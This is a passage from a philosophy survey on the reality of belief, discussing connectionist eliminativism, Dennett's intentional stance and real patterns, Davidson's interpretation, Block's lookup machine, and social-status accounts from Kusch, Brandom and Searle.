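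To illustrate separate causation, Ramsey and colleagues imagined that Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. It makes sense to say that she went to talk to her assistant and that the e-mail played no part that day, although it would have been enough to bring her in on another day. In their second example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying about his evening. We assume that Clouseau inferred the lie from the first fact, the second or both, and that only one of these accounts of his reasoning is true.

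### Where the network keeps "dogs have fur"

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network with sixteen input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen propositions, some true and some false, such as that dogs have fur, each coded as a pattern of ones and zeros. After each answer, a standard procedure called backpropagation adjusted the strengths of the connections, or weights, to reduce the error. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained a second network of the same design on the same propositions plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and nobody could identify a particular difference that represented the added proposition.

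A much simpler network shows why. It has three inputs, each with its own weight, and its output is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are switched on. An output of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false".

| Proposition | Input | Output with weights 1, 0, 1 | Output with weights 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats have fur | 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish have fur | 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 |

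With the weights 1, 0, 1, the network is right about dogs and cats but has not yet learned about fish. Only the weights 0, 1, 0 give the right answer for all three propositions, so to teach the network about fish we have to change every weight, including those that gave the right answer about dogs.

This is the first part of the case against beliefs. The same weights contribute to every judgement in the larger network too, so no part of it is the belief that dogs have fur. When the network outputs that dogs have fur, we cannot say that its information about dogs was active and its information about fish was not, as we could say of Alice's reasons.

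The other part of the argument is about what different believers share. The small network classifies "dogs have fur" as true under both settings, but every weight differs between them. Ramsey and colleagues argued that countless networks could store this information without sharing any feature that connectionist theory can describe. "Believes that dogs have fur" would then not pick out a kind that scientists could generalise about, though they had hoped to generalise in this way about the people who remember the policeman and the hippie.

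One reply is that beliefs may be discrete at a higher level of description. Retraining the small network changes its answer about fish but not its answers about dogs and cats. If we describe the network by what it accepts, it has learned one thing at a time, much as Henry forgot one thing. But this reply does not deal with Alice and Clouseau, because we cannot tell from a list of what a system accepts which item produced a particular conclusion. A defender of beliefs might look for the missing causes in the patterns of activity that each proposition produces in the middle layer. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns last only while the network is processing the proposition. They could at most be passing thoughts rather than beliefs, since even when Ana is asleep, she still believes that it will rain.

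Others have denied that folk psychology requires what Ramsey and colleagues say it does. Radu Bogdan holds that everyday psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, which does not commit anyone to a particular design of the mind. Frances Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionism's failure to vindicate folk psychology would not make it false, just as quantum physics does not imply there are no tables. These replies are stronger against the claim that folk psychology requires beliefs to be stored separately than against the claim that it requires them to be separate causes. People do argue, in court for example, about which of someone's reasons led her to act, and they seem to think there is an answer.

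### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many philosophers have thought they could dismiss eliminativism without studying brains or networks. Churchland asserts that there are no beliefs. They object that asserting something sincerely expresses a belief, and that giving reasons for it is an attempt to make others believe it. They conclude that if Churchland is right, he has not sincerely asserted anything, and no one has reason to take him seriously.

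Churchland answered the charge of self-refutation with a parody. Vitalists held that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. In the parody, a vitalist argues that nobody can coherently deny this, because anyone without vital spirit would be dead, and a dead person's noises mean nothing. The argument is bad because it relies on the vitalist's account of being alive, which his opponent rejects. In the same way, the charge relies on the assumption that asserting something means expressing a belief. An eliminativist expects a better theory to give another account of what people do when they speak and argue.

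This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but it leaves eliminativists with something to explain. Biologists eventually explained in chemical terms what distinguishes the living from the dead. Nobody has yet explained what distinguishes a sincere assertion from a lie, or a good reason from a bad one, without mentioning what people take to be true. Until someone does, eliminativists cannot explain what they are doing when they assert that there are no beliefs.

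### The norms of reasoning

In *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, Kozak has recently argued for realism from the connection between beliefs and reasons. Putnam and the logician W. V. Quine had argued that we should accept the existence of whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without, including numbers. Kozak adapts this argument to beliefs, claiming that theories of reasoning need them to explain how norms of rationality affect what people do.

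Kozak's example of a norm is modus tollens, the rule that from "if p then q" and "not q" we may infer "not p". Suppose Ana accepts that if it rained in the night, the path is wet. She sees that the path is dry and concludes that it did not rain. Kozak argues that she went from one set of attitudes to another, and that the two must be causally connected unless something supernatural happened. He concludes that beliefs are causes, and that their content must stay the same over time and between people, or there would be no fact about whether anyone had followed the rule.

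Kozak acknowledges that people often reason badly. In one experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people which cards they should turn over to test a rule. In Kozak's version, the cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and the rule is that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The correct answer is the 8 and the red card. Fewer than one in ten of Wason's subjects answered correctly. Kozak replies that his argument needs only some people to be guided by logic some of the time.

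In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko accepts that the argument is sound if norms of rationality causally influence behaviour, but he denies that they do. We can judge people's reasoning by a norm that did not produce it. In his view, we pick up ways of reasoning without intending to, others criticise them, and the criticism improves them through processes we don't control either. He concedes that it may be "a high price" to deny that anyone can intentionally adopt a norm of reasoning.

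Kozak's argument is weakest where he says that Ana must accept the rule itself. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that if we had to accept a rule of inference as a further premise before using it, we would need another rule to apply that premise, and so on without end. So we must be able to follow some rules without first believing them. But Ana's conclusion still seems to depend on what she takes to be true about rain and the path, and Posłajko has to explain that without appealing to beliefs as causes.

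Kozak also argues that eliminativists cannot treat "belief" as an outdated everyday word, because it is now a technical term in logic and psychology. This is a weak defence, since "phlogiston" was also a technical term and was still abandoned. Even if his argument succeeds, it does not support Fodor in particular, because Kozak allows that beliefs may be dispositions. He also allows that they may be real in the way that a newborn's score of 10 on the Apgar scale of health is real, although the score did not exist before doctors introduced the scale.

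## Belief as a pattern found by interpretation, 1971 to 1991

On Daniel Dennett's view, Ana has beliefs if we can reliably predict what she does by treating her as someone with beliefs and desires, and her beliefs are the ones we ascribe to her when we predict her best. He complained in *Real Patterns* (1991) that philosophers allowed only two answers to whether there are beliefs. Either scientists would find beliefs in the head, as they had found viruses, or we should give beliefs up, as we gave up banshees. Dennett's view also fills a gap left by Ryle's followers, who had no account of what makes one combination of beliefs and desires fit Ana's dispositions better than another. For Dennett, the better combination is the one that lets us predict more.

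### How to predict a move

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of someone playing chess against a computer. She can try to predict its next move in three ways. If she takes the physical stance, she works from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to track. If she takes the design stance, she assumes the machine will follow its program, and she works through the program herself. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance. She works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the position on the board, and expects the computer to make it.

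The easier stances are riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program is bad at chess.

Ana's brother takes the design stance when he predicts that her alarm clock will ring at seven, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. He takes the intentional stance towards Ana. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set this stance out as a procedure, which her brother could follow on Tuesday evening:

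1. He decides to treat Ana as a rational agent.
2. He works out what she ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the truths that matter to her and that her experience has put within her reach. She heard the forecast and has to walk to the bus, so she ought to believe that it will rain. She could also have counted how often the forecaster said "cloud", but that does not matter to her, so he ascribes no belief about it.
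3. He works out what she ought to want. People want food, comfort, survival and freedom from pain, and whatever they think will help them get these things. Ana will be more comfortable if she stays dry.
4. He predicts that she will do what serves her desires best if her beliefs are true, so he expects her to take the umbrella.

If Wednesday stays dry, Ana's belief that it will rain is false, so the rule about truths does not account for it. Dennett answered that a false belief needs a special history, made up mainly of true beliefs. Ana believed, correctly, that the forecaster had predicted rain and that forecasters are usually right.

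Ana's brother can interpret her remark about sunshine in the same way. He should normally assume that people believe what they say, but he can't explain the missing umbrella if he decides that she expects sunshine. Deciding that she expects rain and wants to tease him lets him explain both the remark and the umbrella.

Dennett accepted the objection that had defeated behavioural definitions, that behaviour shows what someone believes only given what they want. But on his account, an interpreter can ascribe beliefs and desires together. She starts from what a creature of that kind needs and is in a position to know, and assumes that natural selection has left it believing and wanting roughly what it should. She then corrects the whole set of ascriptions as she watches what the creature does.

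### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

Dennett argued that this does not make everything a believer. He imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. He excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay where it was, and we learn nothing more by ascribing beliefs to it.

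Dennett allowed that even a thermostat has beliefs, since we can predict what it does by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. He granted that this is a very poor sort of belief. If we connected the same device to a water tank, its state would concern the water level instead. But if we gave it eyes to see people shivering, taught it about winters in Winnipeg and let it buy its own fuel, it would be very hard to use for anything but heating a building, and we would have much more reason to say that it has beliefs about temperature. Dennett thought that real belief begins at no particular point in this series.

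Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with much of this but thought that Dennett should not have counted thermostats as having beliefs. His "unity condition" lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites cases that nothing simpler would unite. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe all the cases in terms of one stimulus and one movement. But an animal may respond to many different sights and smells with different actions that have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring it food. Ana meets the condition because taking an umbrella, bringing in washing and covering a bicycle involve different movements, and they belong together only as sensible things to do before rain.

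Another worry is that belief might be only a convenience for creatures who can't predict behavior from physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so would not need the intentional stance to predict us. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by other people, could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that unless the Martians see this, they have missed a real pattern. He wrote that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

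### One word, two sciences

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, also from 1981, Dennett described the everyday notion of belief using Reichenbach's terms "abstracta" (constructs) and "illata" (inferred things). In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) quotes several of Dennett's passages that do not quite agree. In one, the beliefs of folk psychology are abstracta, while in another the ordinary notion places them "somewhere midway" between abstracta and illata.

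Dennett argued for the abstract side with a story about a murder. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests him. Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. None of them need have said this, even to themselves, and their experiences have been so different that it is hard to think of an inner state they all share. Stich answered, in line with his view of Mrs T, that their inner states need only be similar enough for our purposes.

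Still, people also talk about beliefs as if they were separate inner causes, which would make them illata. Dennett therefore proposed a "divorce" between two theories. Intentional system theory would deal with abstracta and, like decision theory and game theory, describe what any rational system ought to believe and do, however it is built. Sub-personal cognitive psychology would deal with illata, the actual inner states and processes that make a person behave roughly as the first theory requires.

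One of his examples from 1971 shows why he wanted both. He predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He could predict this without knowing anything about how mathematicians calculate, and he would have predicted the same of Martians, so he could not learn how the mathematicians calculated from the prediction's success. Anyone who explains intelligent behaviour by ascribing beliefs, he wrote, has taken out a loan of intelligence, which she must repay by finding mechanisms that are not themselves intelligent.

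Peijnenburg objects that this division discards what is interesting about beliefs, which is that they are mixed. When Ana's brother says that she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain, he seems to mean both that taking it was sensible and that something in her led her to do it. Dennett's first science would cover only why the action was sensible, and his second only the mechanism that produced it. The objection is good if the aim is to describe what people ordinarily mean. It is weaker as advice to scientists, who have often gained by separating things that people ran together, as physicists did with temperature and quantity of heat.

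After separating beliefs from the mechanism, Dennett compared them to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is a point in the empty space in the middle, but an engineer can use it to work out when the ring will tip over. In *Real Patterns* he reported that critics had attacked the comparison from both sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real.

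Dennett answered with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but nobody has a use for it. If we ask whether abstract objects exist, we have to treat the two points alike. Dennett thought it more useful to ask why we take centres of gravity seriously and ignore the sock centre. He answered that centres of gravity let us represent real forces clearly. He then had to say what makes a belief more like a centre of gravity than like the sock centre.

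### Shorter than the bit map

Dennett began with six printed pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on across each row, which made five black bars. It also changed some dots at random. Dennett called the pattern "bar code" and the changes noise. One frame was almost perfect, two had 25% noise, and one had so much that nobody could see any bars.

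Dennett decided which frames contain a pattern by imagining that someone has to send one to another person. The sender can always transmit a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. If she can send an exact copy in fewer bits, the frame contains a real pattern. Dennett based this test on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which counts a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. A pattern can be real even if nobody ever finds it, because the shorter description only has to exist.

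For a frame with little noise, the sender can say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". She needs ten bits to name a dot, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and there are 900 dots. If 1% of the dots are wrong, she has to name nine of them, which takes 90 bits. If 25% are wrong, she has to name 225, and her list is much longer than the bit map. However, a list is a wasteful way to record so many exceptions. If each dot has probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the best possible code needs on average about

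900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Leaving out the few bits needed to describe the bars themselves, this gives:

| Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

At 25% noise, the bars are still a real pattern by Dennett's test, although the sender's description is less than a fifth shorter than the bit map. At 50% noise, it is no shorter, so there is no pattern left.

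Usually we do not want an exact copy. If the sender cares only that there are bars and that a quarter of the dots are wrong, she can say just that. Likewise, when Ana's brother says "she expects rain", he leaves out which hand she will use to pick up the umbrella, and he accepts that she will sometimes forget it.

Dennett's test may be too easy to pass, because people can divide the same data into pattern and noise in a great many ways. With a long enough codebook, someone could interpret the vibrations of a stone as a game of chess. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test that also measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can compute the interpretation. The stone would fail because the codebook would have to contain the whole game.

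### A chess player made of squares

Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, to get from dots to beliefs. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off.

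If three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the cells around them are off, each end cell has one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. A glider, which is an arrangement of five cells, reappears after four ticks one square further along a diagonal. The cells only go on and off and never move, but anyone who watches the grid soon begins to predict where gliders will go without calculating the state of each cell.

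People have proved that a general-purpose computer can be built in Conway's Game of Life out of gliders and similar objects. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. If the computer were playing chess, someone who knew this could predict its next move by thinking about chess for a minute, while someone who knew only Conway's rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess player is real, but the grid contains nothing beyond the cells, which are all visible.

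The example is good evidence that higher-level patterns can be real and useful even when everything beneath them follows a simple rule. It does not show that beliefs could exist without inner sentences, because Dennett's chess player runs on a computer that stores symbols. Fodor could therefore accept the example.

Dennett had a separate argument against Fodor, who in effect compared people to the bar-code frames, with a perfect pattern under the noise. Dennett made similar bars by a different process. He scattered black dots more thickly around five positions, which gave blurred grey stripes. A computer then picked small groups of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. After many rounds the stripes had fairly sharp edges, although no step had printed a bar. Dennett thought language sharpens beliefs in a similar way. In *True Believers* a customer asks for some baked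 beans, and the waiter asks how many. Most of us have never wanted a particular number of beans, but if we had to answer, we might later suppose we had wanted forty all along. Similarly, Ana has to say either that it will rain or that it won't, even if her state of mind is less definite than either sentence.

### Two winning systems

Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations take longer. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that his own can't be an illusion, because he would have lost all his money betting on it.

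Suppose they bet one euro at even odds and Jones is right 70% of the time. He gains on average 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 euros a bet, and Brown gains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If Jones can place three bets while Brown is working out one, he makes 1.20 euros in the time Brown makes 0.90. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and which is better to use depends on how much time the bettor has and how costly his mistakes are.

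### Interpreting Kurt

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also held that beliefs are what an interpreter can find. He considered the hardest case, in which the interpreter knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. He called this radical interpretation.

Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet". We could work out what the sentence means if we knew that he believed it was raining, or what he believes if we knew what the sentence means, but at the start we know neither. Davidson proposed starting with the sentences Kurt holds true. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but we can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before we know what it means.

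We then observe that Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true mostly when it is raining near them. To infer the sentence's meaning from this, we have to assume that they are mostly right about the weather. Davidson called the general form of this assumption the principle of charity. Under this principle, we interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. We can then suppose that when a German speaker says "Es regnet", the sentence is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time. As we interpret more sentences, we look for what each word contributes, and we may conclude that Kurt is sometimes mistaken.

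Interpretation needs charity, the assumption that Kurt is right about most things, because without it we could take "Es regnet" to mean that there are elephants in the street, and suppose that he falsely believes this whenever it rains. Charity plays much the same role as Dennett's rule that we should ascribe the beliefs a creature ought to have. Both rules presuppose an interpreter who already has beliefs, so neither could explain how there came to be any believers.

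More than one interpretation may fit everything Kurt says and does. This did not alarm Davidson. Dennett quotes him as saying that we do not conclude that temperature is unreal just because air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius. We can convert any reading on one scale to the other, so both scales record the same facts.

Dennett thought that interpretations could differ more seriously. He imagined Brown and Jones each interpreting Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and over the years they predict her about equally well, but each sometimes succeeds where the other fails. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If Brown is right, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. No formula converts one interpretation into the other,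 because they lead to different predictions. Yet Dennett held that both might describe real patterns, and that there need be no deeper fact about which beliefs were Ella's.

He thought we can reject an interpretation if its defenders have to rescue it with ever more far-fetched stories. He also allowed that in many cases one of two rivals will eventually prove better. In 1981 he had called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being "practically negligible", so Ella's case matters mainly for what we think a belief is. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner states would say that Brown or Jones must have been wrong about her, even if nobody could ever find out which.

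### Does success make an ascription true?

A critic of Dennett may say that treating Ana as expecting rain can be useful even if she doesn't expect it, just as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well although much of what it implied about the heavens was false. Stich called Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning someone who treats a theory as a tool for prediction and not as a description of what is there. Dennett had invited the label by writing in the 1970s that beliefs could be "idealized fictions" in a calculation.

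He later spoke more like a realist, though not consistently. *True Believers* describes belief as perfectly objective. In 1987, as *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* recounts, he sketched a consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, although we cannot do without talking about them. In 1991 he declined to say whether he was a realist, but he insisted that success needs an explanation. Sailors do better off the coast of Maine with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart is accurate. By contrast, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers claim to see.

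A defender of Dennett can add that the comparison with Ptolemy assumes that beliefs are like planets, which have properties beyond where they will appear in the sky. If a belief is an abstractum, the pattern is all that a belief ascription describes. So the charge succeeds only if people who ascribe beliefs mean to claim that something lies behind the pattern.

Stich thought they do, and he also denied that assuming people are rational gives the best predictions. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett sometimes wrote that we have no coherent way to describe the beliefs of people who fall short of rationality. If that were so, psychologists could not describe what people do wrong in Wason's card experiment. At other times Dennett said, more plausibly,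 that we begin by assuming full rationality and adjust for the failings we learn about.

Stich preferred to do without the ideal of perfect rationality. He held that we compare others with ourselves, which is why we easily understand mistakes we might make and are baffled by ones we cannot imagine making. He also doubted that natural selection guarantees rational believers. An animal that has fallen ill after a meal may do well to avoid all similar food, even if most of it is harmless. The objection is strong against a fixed standard of rationality, but it does little to undermine the idea that beliefs are patterns, because an interpreter could look for the pattern that best predicts what a boy who is bad at sums will do.

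### A machine that looks up every reply

Dennett made a more damaging concession in his reply to Stich, agreeing that it would be startling to discover that some "people" were "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians", and that we might then stop regarding them as believers. Stich pointed out that on Dennett's definition they would still be believers, because we could predict them as well as before. The puppets are like the radio-controlled doll that Lewis's definition excludes.

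In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses the same difficulty more sharply, because nobody controls it. Its makers have stored every possible sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It can discuss the weather or its childhood as sensibly as a person can, but it only plays back stored lines. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, and not only on what it does or would do.

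Bennett's unity condition does not obviously exclude this machine. The sensible remarks it would make about rain may have only their subject in common, and Bennett held that what matters is how a creature behaves, or would behave, in different situations.

A better reply is that the machine would be impossibly large. Suppose the person typing can say any of ten things at each of a hundred turns. The machine then needs stored replies for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett stressed in *True Believers* that the demands on a system grow explosively as it has to deal with more things, and that a brain somehow copes while remaining compact and fast. Although his definition mentions only prediction, he thought it severely limits what a believer could be like inside. Anything we could actually meet and predict as well as we predict Ana would have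 to work out its replies.

This is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice. But Block needed only a machine that is possible in principle, because Dennett was saying what it is to be a believer, and such an account should hold for imaginary cases too. Dennett must either accept that the machine would have beliefs, which few people find plausible, or add a condition about what goes on inside it. If he adds that condition, believing is no longer just a matter of being predictable in the right way.

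### Did Ana's belief make her take the umbrella?

Davidson had argued in 1963 that when we explain an action by someone's reasons, we are naming its causes. Suppose Ana expects rain and has also promised to return the umbrella to a neighbour. Like Alice, who had two reasons to go to her office, she may have acted on only one of them, and Davidson thought that the reason she acted on was the one that caused her action. He later argued that every mental event is also a physical event and has its effects under strict physical laws, although there are no strict laws about beliefs as such. On his view, when Ana reaches the door and remembers that it will rain, her remembering is a physical event in her body, and it causes her to reach for the umbrella.

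In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this sort has already found a causal power, so he did not need to find a particular physical event to be the cause. His example was a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would understand it. The colour of the lettering would matter much less than what people took the sign to mean. We can test such claims by changing one thing at a time, as scientists do with other causes. For example, we could change the forecast Ana hears from rain to sun, then change only the announcer's voice, and see which change affects what she does with the umbrella.

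Even if a belief is a pattern, it can explain an action, because a person can have the belief without taking the action. Ana's belief that it would rain would not explain why she took the umbrella if having that belief included taking it. But she already had the belief at three in the morning, before she took anything, and she would have had it even if she had stayed in bed all day. What she does on Wednesday is a further event, which her brother could predict from the rest of the pattern.

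A critic may reply that at three in the morning there was only Ana's brain, and that her brain caused everything she did. Bennett suggests how to accept this and keep the explanation. Each thing an animal does to get food may have a deeper and more precise chemical explanation, but no single chemical explanation covers them all. A neuroscientist could explain how Ana's arm moved, but we can also infer from her brother's explanation that she would have taken a raincoat if the umbrella had been missing.

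Davidson's case of two reasons is harder for Dennett. Suppose that either the forecast of rain or her promise would have been enough for Ana to take the umbrella. If we change only the forecast or cancel only the promise, she still takes it. For Davidson, there can still be a fact about which reason moved her. Dennett has to look for that fact elsewhere in the pattern, for example in whether she walks straight past the neighbour's door. If nothing she does or would do favours one reason over the other, he must say that there is no fact of the matter, as he did about the beliefs of people who seem to be deceiving themselves.

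## Belief as a social status and a social product, 1979 to 2025

Dennett's interpreter ascribes beliefs to Ana to predict what she will do, and this doesn't change anything about her. Her brother, by contrast, can tell her what he thinks she believes, ask her to defend it, and reproach her for acting as if she believed the opposite. Some philosophers and social scientists have concluded that belief is a product of society, but they have meant two different things by this.

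The causal claim is that people bring about one another's beliefs, or the capacity to have them, by teaching and correcting. Ana's accent has causes of this sort. She got it from the people she grew up among, but she would still have it if everyone else vanished. The constitutive claim is that to have a belief is to have a certain standing among other people. A banknote has its value in this way, and would be only a piece of paper without other people to accept it. Curry, in *How scientific psychology shapes minds*, calls the causal kind of construction "etiological" and the constitutive kind "ontological". He points out that people could shape one another's minds a great deal without the constitutive claim being true.

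### An umpire's call

In *The Social Construction of Mind* (1979), the sociologist Jeff Coulter argued that we should explain mental words by the public rules for using them, not by private objects they name. The philosopher and psychologist Rom Harré likewise thought people produce much of mental life in conversation. On such views, someone who says "believes" is doing something within a shared practice. When Ana's brother tells his tennis partner that Ana believes it will rain, he may be advising his partner to stay at home, or excusing Ana for not coming to watch.

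People do use ascriptions in these ways, but they could still be reporting something when they do. When a tennis umpire calls a ball out, she changes the score, and she is also right or wrong about where the ball landed.

The philosopher Martin Kusch made a stronger claim, first in a paper of 1997 and then in a book of 1999. Kusch, in *Psychological Knowledge*, argued that folk psychology is a social institution like money, and that "belief" and "believer" are social statuses. His argument about belief has four premises:

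1. To ascribe beliefs fully, a person has to master talk about beliefs.
2. To master that talk, she has to know platitudes about belief, for example that nobody can believe two contradictory claims at once.
3. These platitudes are also norms, which lay down how people ought to act and what they ought to believe.
4. What people ought to do is what their community collectively takes it that they ought to do.

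Kusch concluded that talk about belief is self-referential, like talk about money. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* explains the idea with a coin. When someone calls a metal disc a coin, they are referring to other people's references to it as a coin. Those people are also referring to other people's references, so the system as a whole refers to nothing outside itself.

Kusch was right that the platitudes work as norms. If Ana says it will rain and then hangs out the washing, her brother will ask her to explain herself before he doubts that people who expect rain keep their washing in. Kusch also noticed that interpreters correct one another. The farmer might tell Ana's brother that he has no right to say she expects rain just because an umbrella is missing. Dennett's interpreter works alone and never has to answer to anyone in this way.

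The fourth premise is harder to accept. A whole community of gamblers might agree that one ought to bet on heads after five tails, and they would all be reasoning badly. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about how we talk. Doctors follow many rules when they talk about fevers, but that doesn't make a fever a status they confer.

Kusch tried to show that communities also decide who believes what. He argued that our past use of "belief" does not settle whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley had been assassinated. We might say that she did or that she did not, or invent a word such as "delieve" for her condition. He is right about Mrs T, but having to decide such cases does not make belief a social status, since we also have to decide where baldness begins and baldness is not a social status.

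His other evidence came from anthropology. Rodney Needham argued in 1972 that many languages have no word that matches "believe". Translators had used a dozen different words for it in Nuer, an African language, and these words also have meanings such as trusting, hoping, obeying and imagining. *Folk Psychology in Cross-Cultural Context* (2025) goes further and argues that explaining people by their beliefs and desires is a practice of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that Samoans manage without it.

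A language's lack of a word for something is weak evidence that its speakers lack the thing. English speakers borrowed "Schadenfreude" from German, but they surely felt it before they had the word. The Samoan example is a problem for the constitutive claim, because if believing something consists in having a status that the practice of ascribing beliefs confers, people without that practice have no beliefs. It is much more plausible that Samoans have beliefs but explain one another in other terms, and perhaps that growing up with those explanations has shaped their minds differently.

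### Keeping score for Ana

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gave a much more detailed account of what the status might be. Brandom compared conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. To believe something, in the sense that matters to Brandom, is to have such a commitment.

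Suppose that Ana meets the farmer and a neighbour on Wednesday morning. The farmer keeps her score as follows:

| What happens | Is Ana committed to its raining? | Is she entitled to this? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that it will rain this afternoon | Yes | Yes, unless someone objects |
| The farmer asks her how she knows | Yes | She has to show that she is |
| She answers that she heard the forecast | Yes | Yes |
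| The neighbour says that the station was repeating last week's forecast | Yes | No |
| Ana takes back what she said | No | The question no longer arises |

After Ana mentions the forecast, the farmer can tell others that it will rain, and if they ask him how he knows, he can refer them to her. He also takes her to be committed to what follows from rain, so he enters on her score that the tennis court will be wet, even if she has never thought about the court. Her brother does not enter this, because he knows that the court has a roof. For Brandom, different people keep different scores, and none of them is official.

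This account deals well with two features of belief that cause trouble for other accounts. A commitment, like a debt, continues while the person is asleep, so Ana can believe at three in the morning that it will rain. Someone who says that there are eight planets is also committed to everything that follows about their number, without needing a separate item in her head for each consequence. But a person who accepts the basic principles of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, and nobody believes all those theorems. Brandom therefore distinguished the commitments that a person acknowledges from those that merely follow, and held that we use "believe" for both.

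Ana's remark to her brother is harder to score. She commits herself to sunshine by telling him to expect it, and she acknowledges a commitment to rain by taking the umbrella. He can record both commitments, but he thinks she believes only one of them. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, argues that we check whether speakers are convinced of what they say before we hold them to it as their belief. If so, the score depends partly on something that was true of Ana before anyone kept score. A follower of Brandom can reply that being convinced just means being ready to act and reason accordingly, but that reply relies heavily on dispositions.

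### Searle's screwdriver

Searle (1995) held in *The Construction of Social Reality* that minds cannot be institutional facts, which he described with the formula "X counts as Y in C". The formula nonetheless seems well suited to a view like Kusch's.

He explained why using the example of a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition are intrinsic features, which it would have whatever anyone thought. But it is a screwdriver only because people made it, use it or regard it as one, and Searle called such features observer-relative. He thought people could still be wrong about them, as someone would be who called the screwdriver a spoon. Regarding something as a screwdriver, however, is an intrinsic feature of the people who do it. In general, Searle wrote, people create observer-relative features through mental states that are themselves intrinsic.

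If Ana's belief fitted the formula, she would have it only because her neighbours accepted that she did. If their acceptance is an intrinsic state, some attitudes are not statuses, and we need a reason to think Ana's belief is different. If their acceptance is a status too, other people must accept that the neighbours have it, and so on without end.

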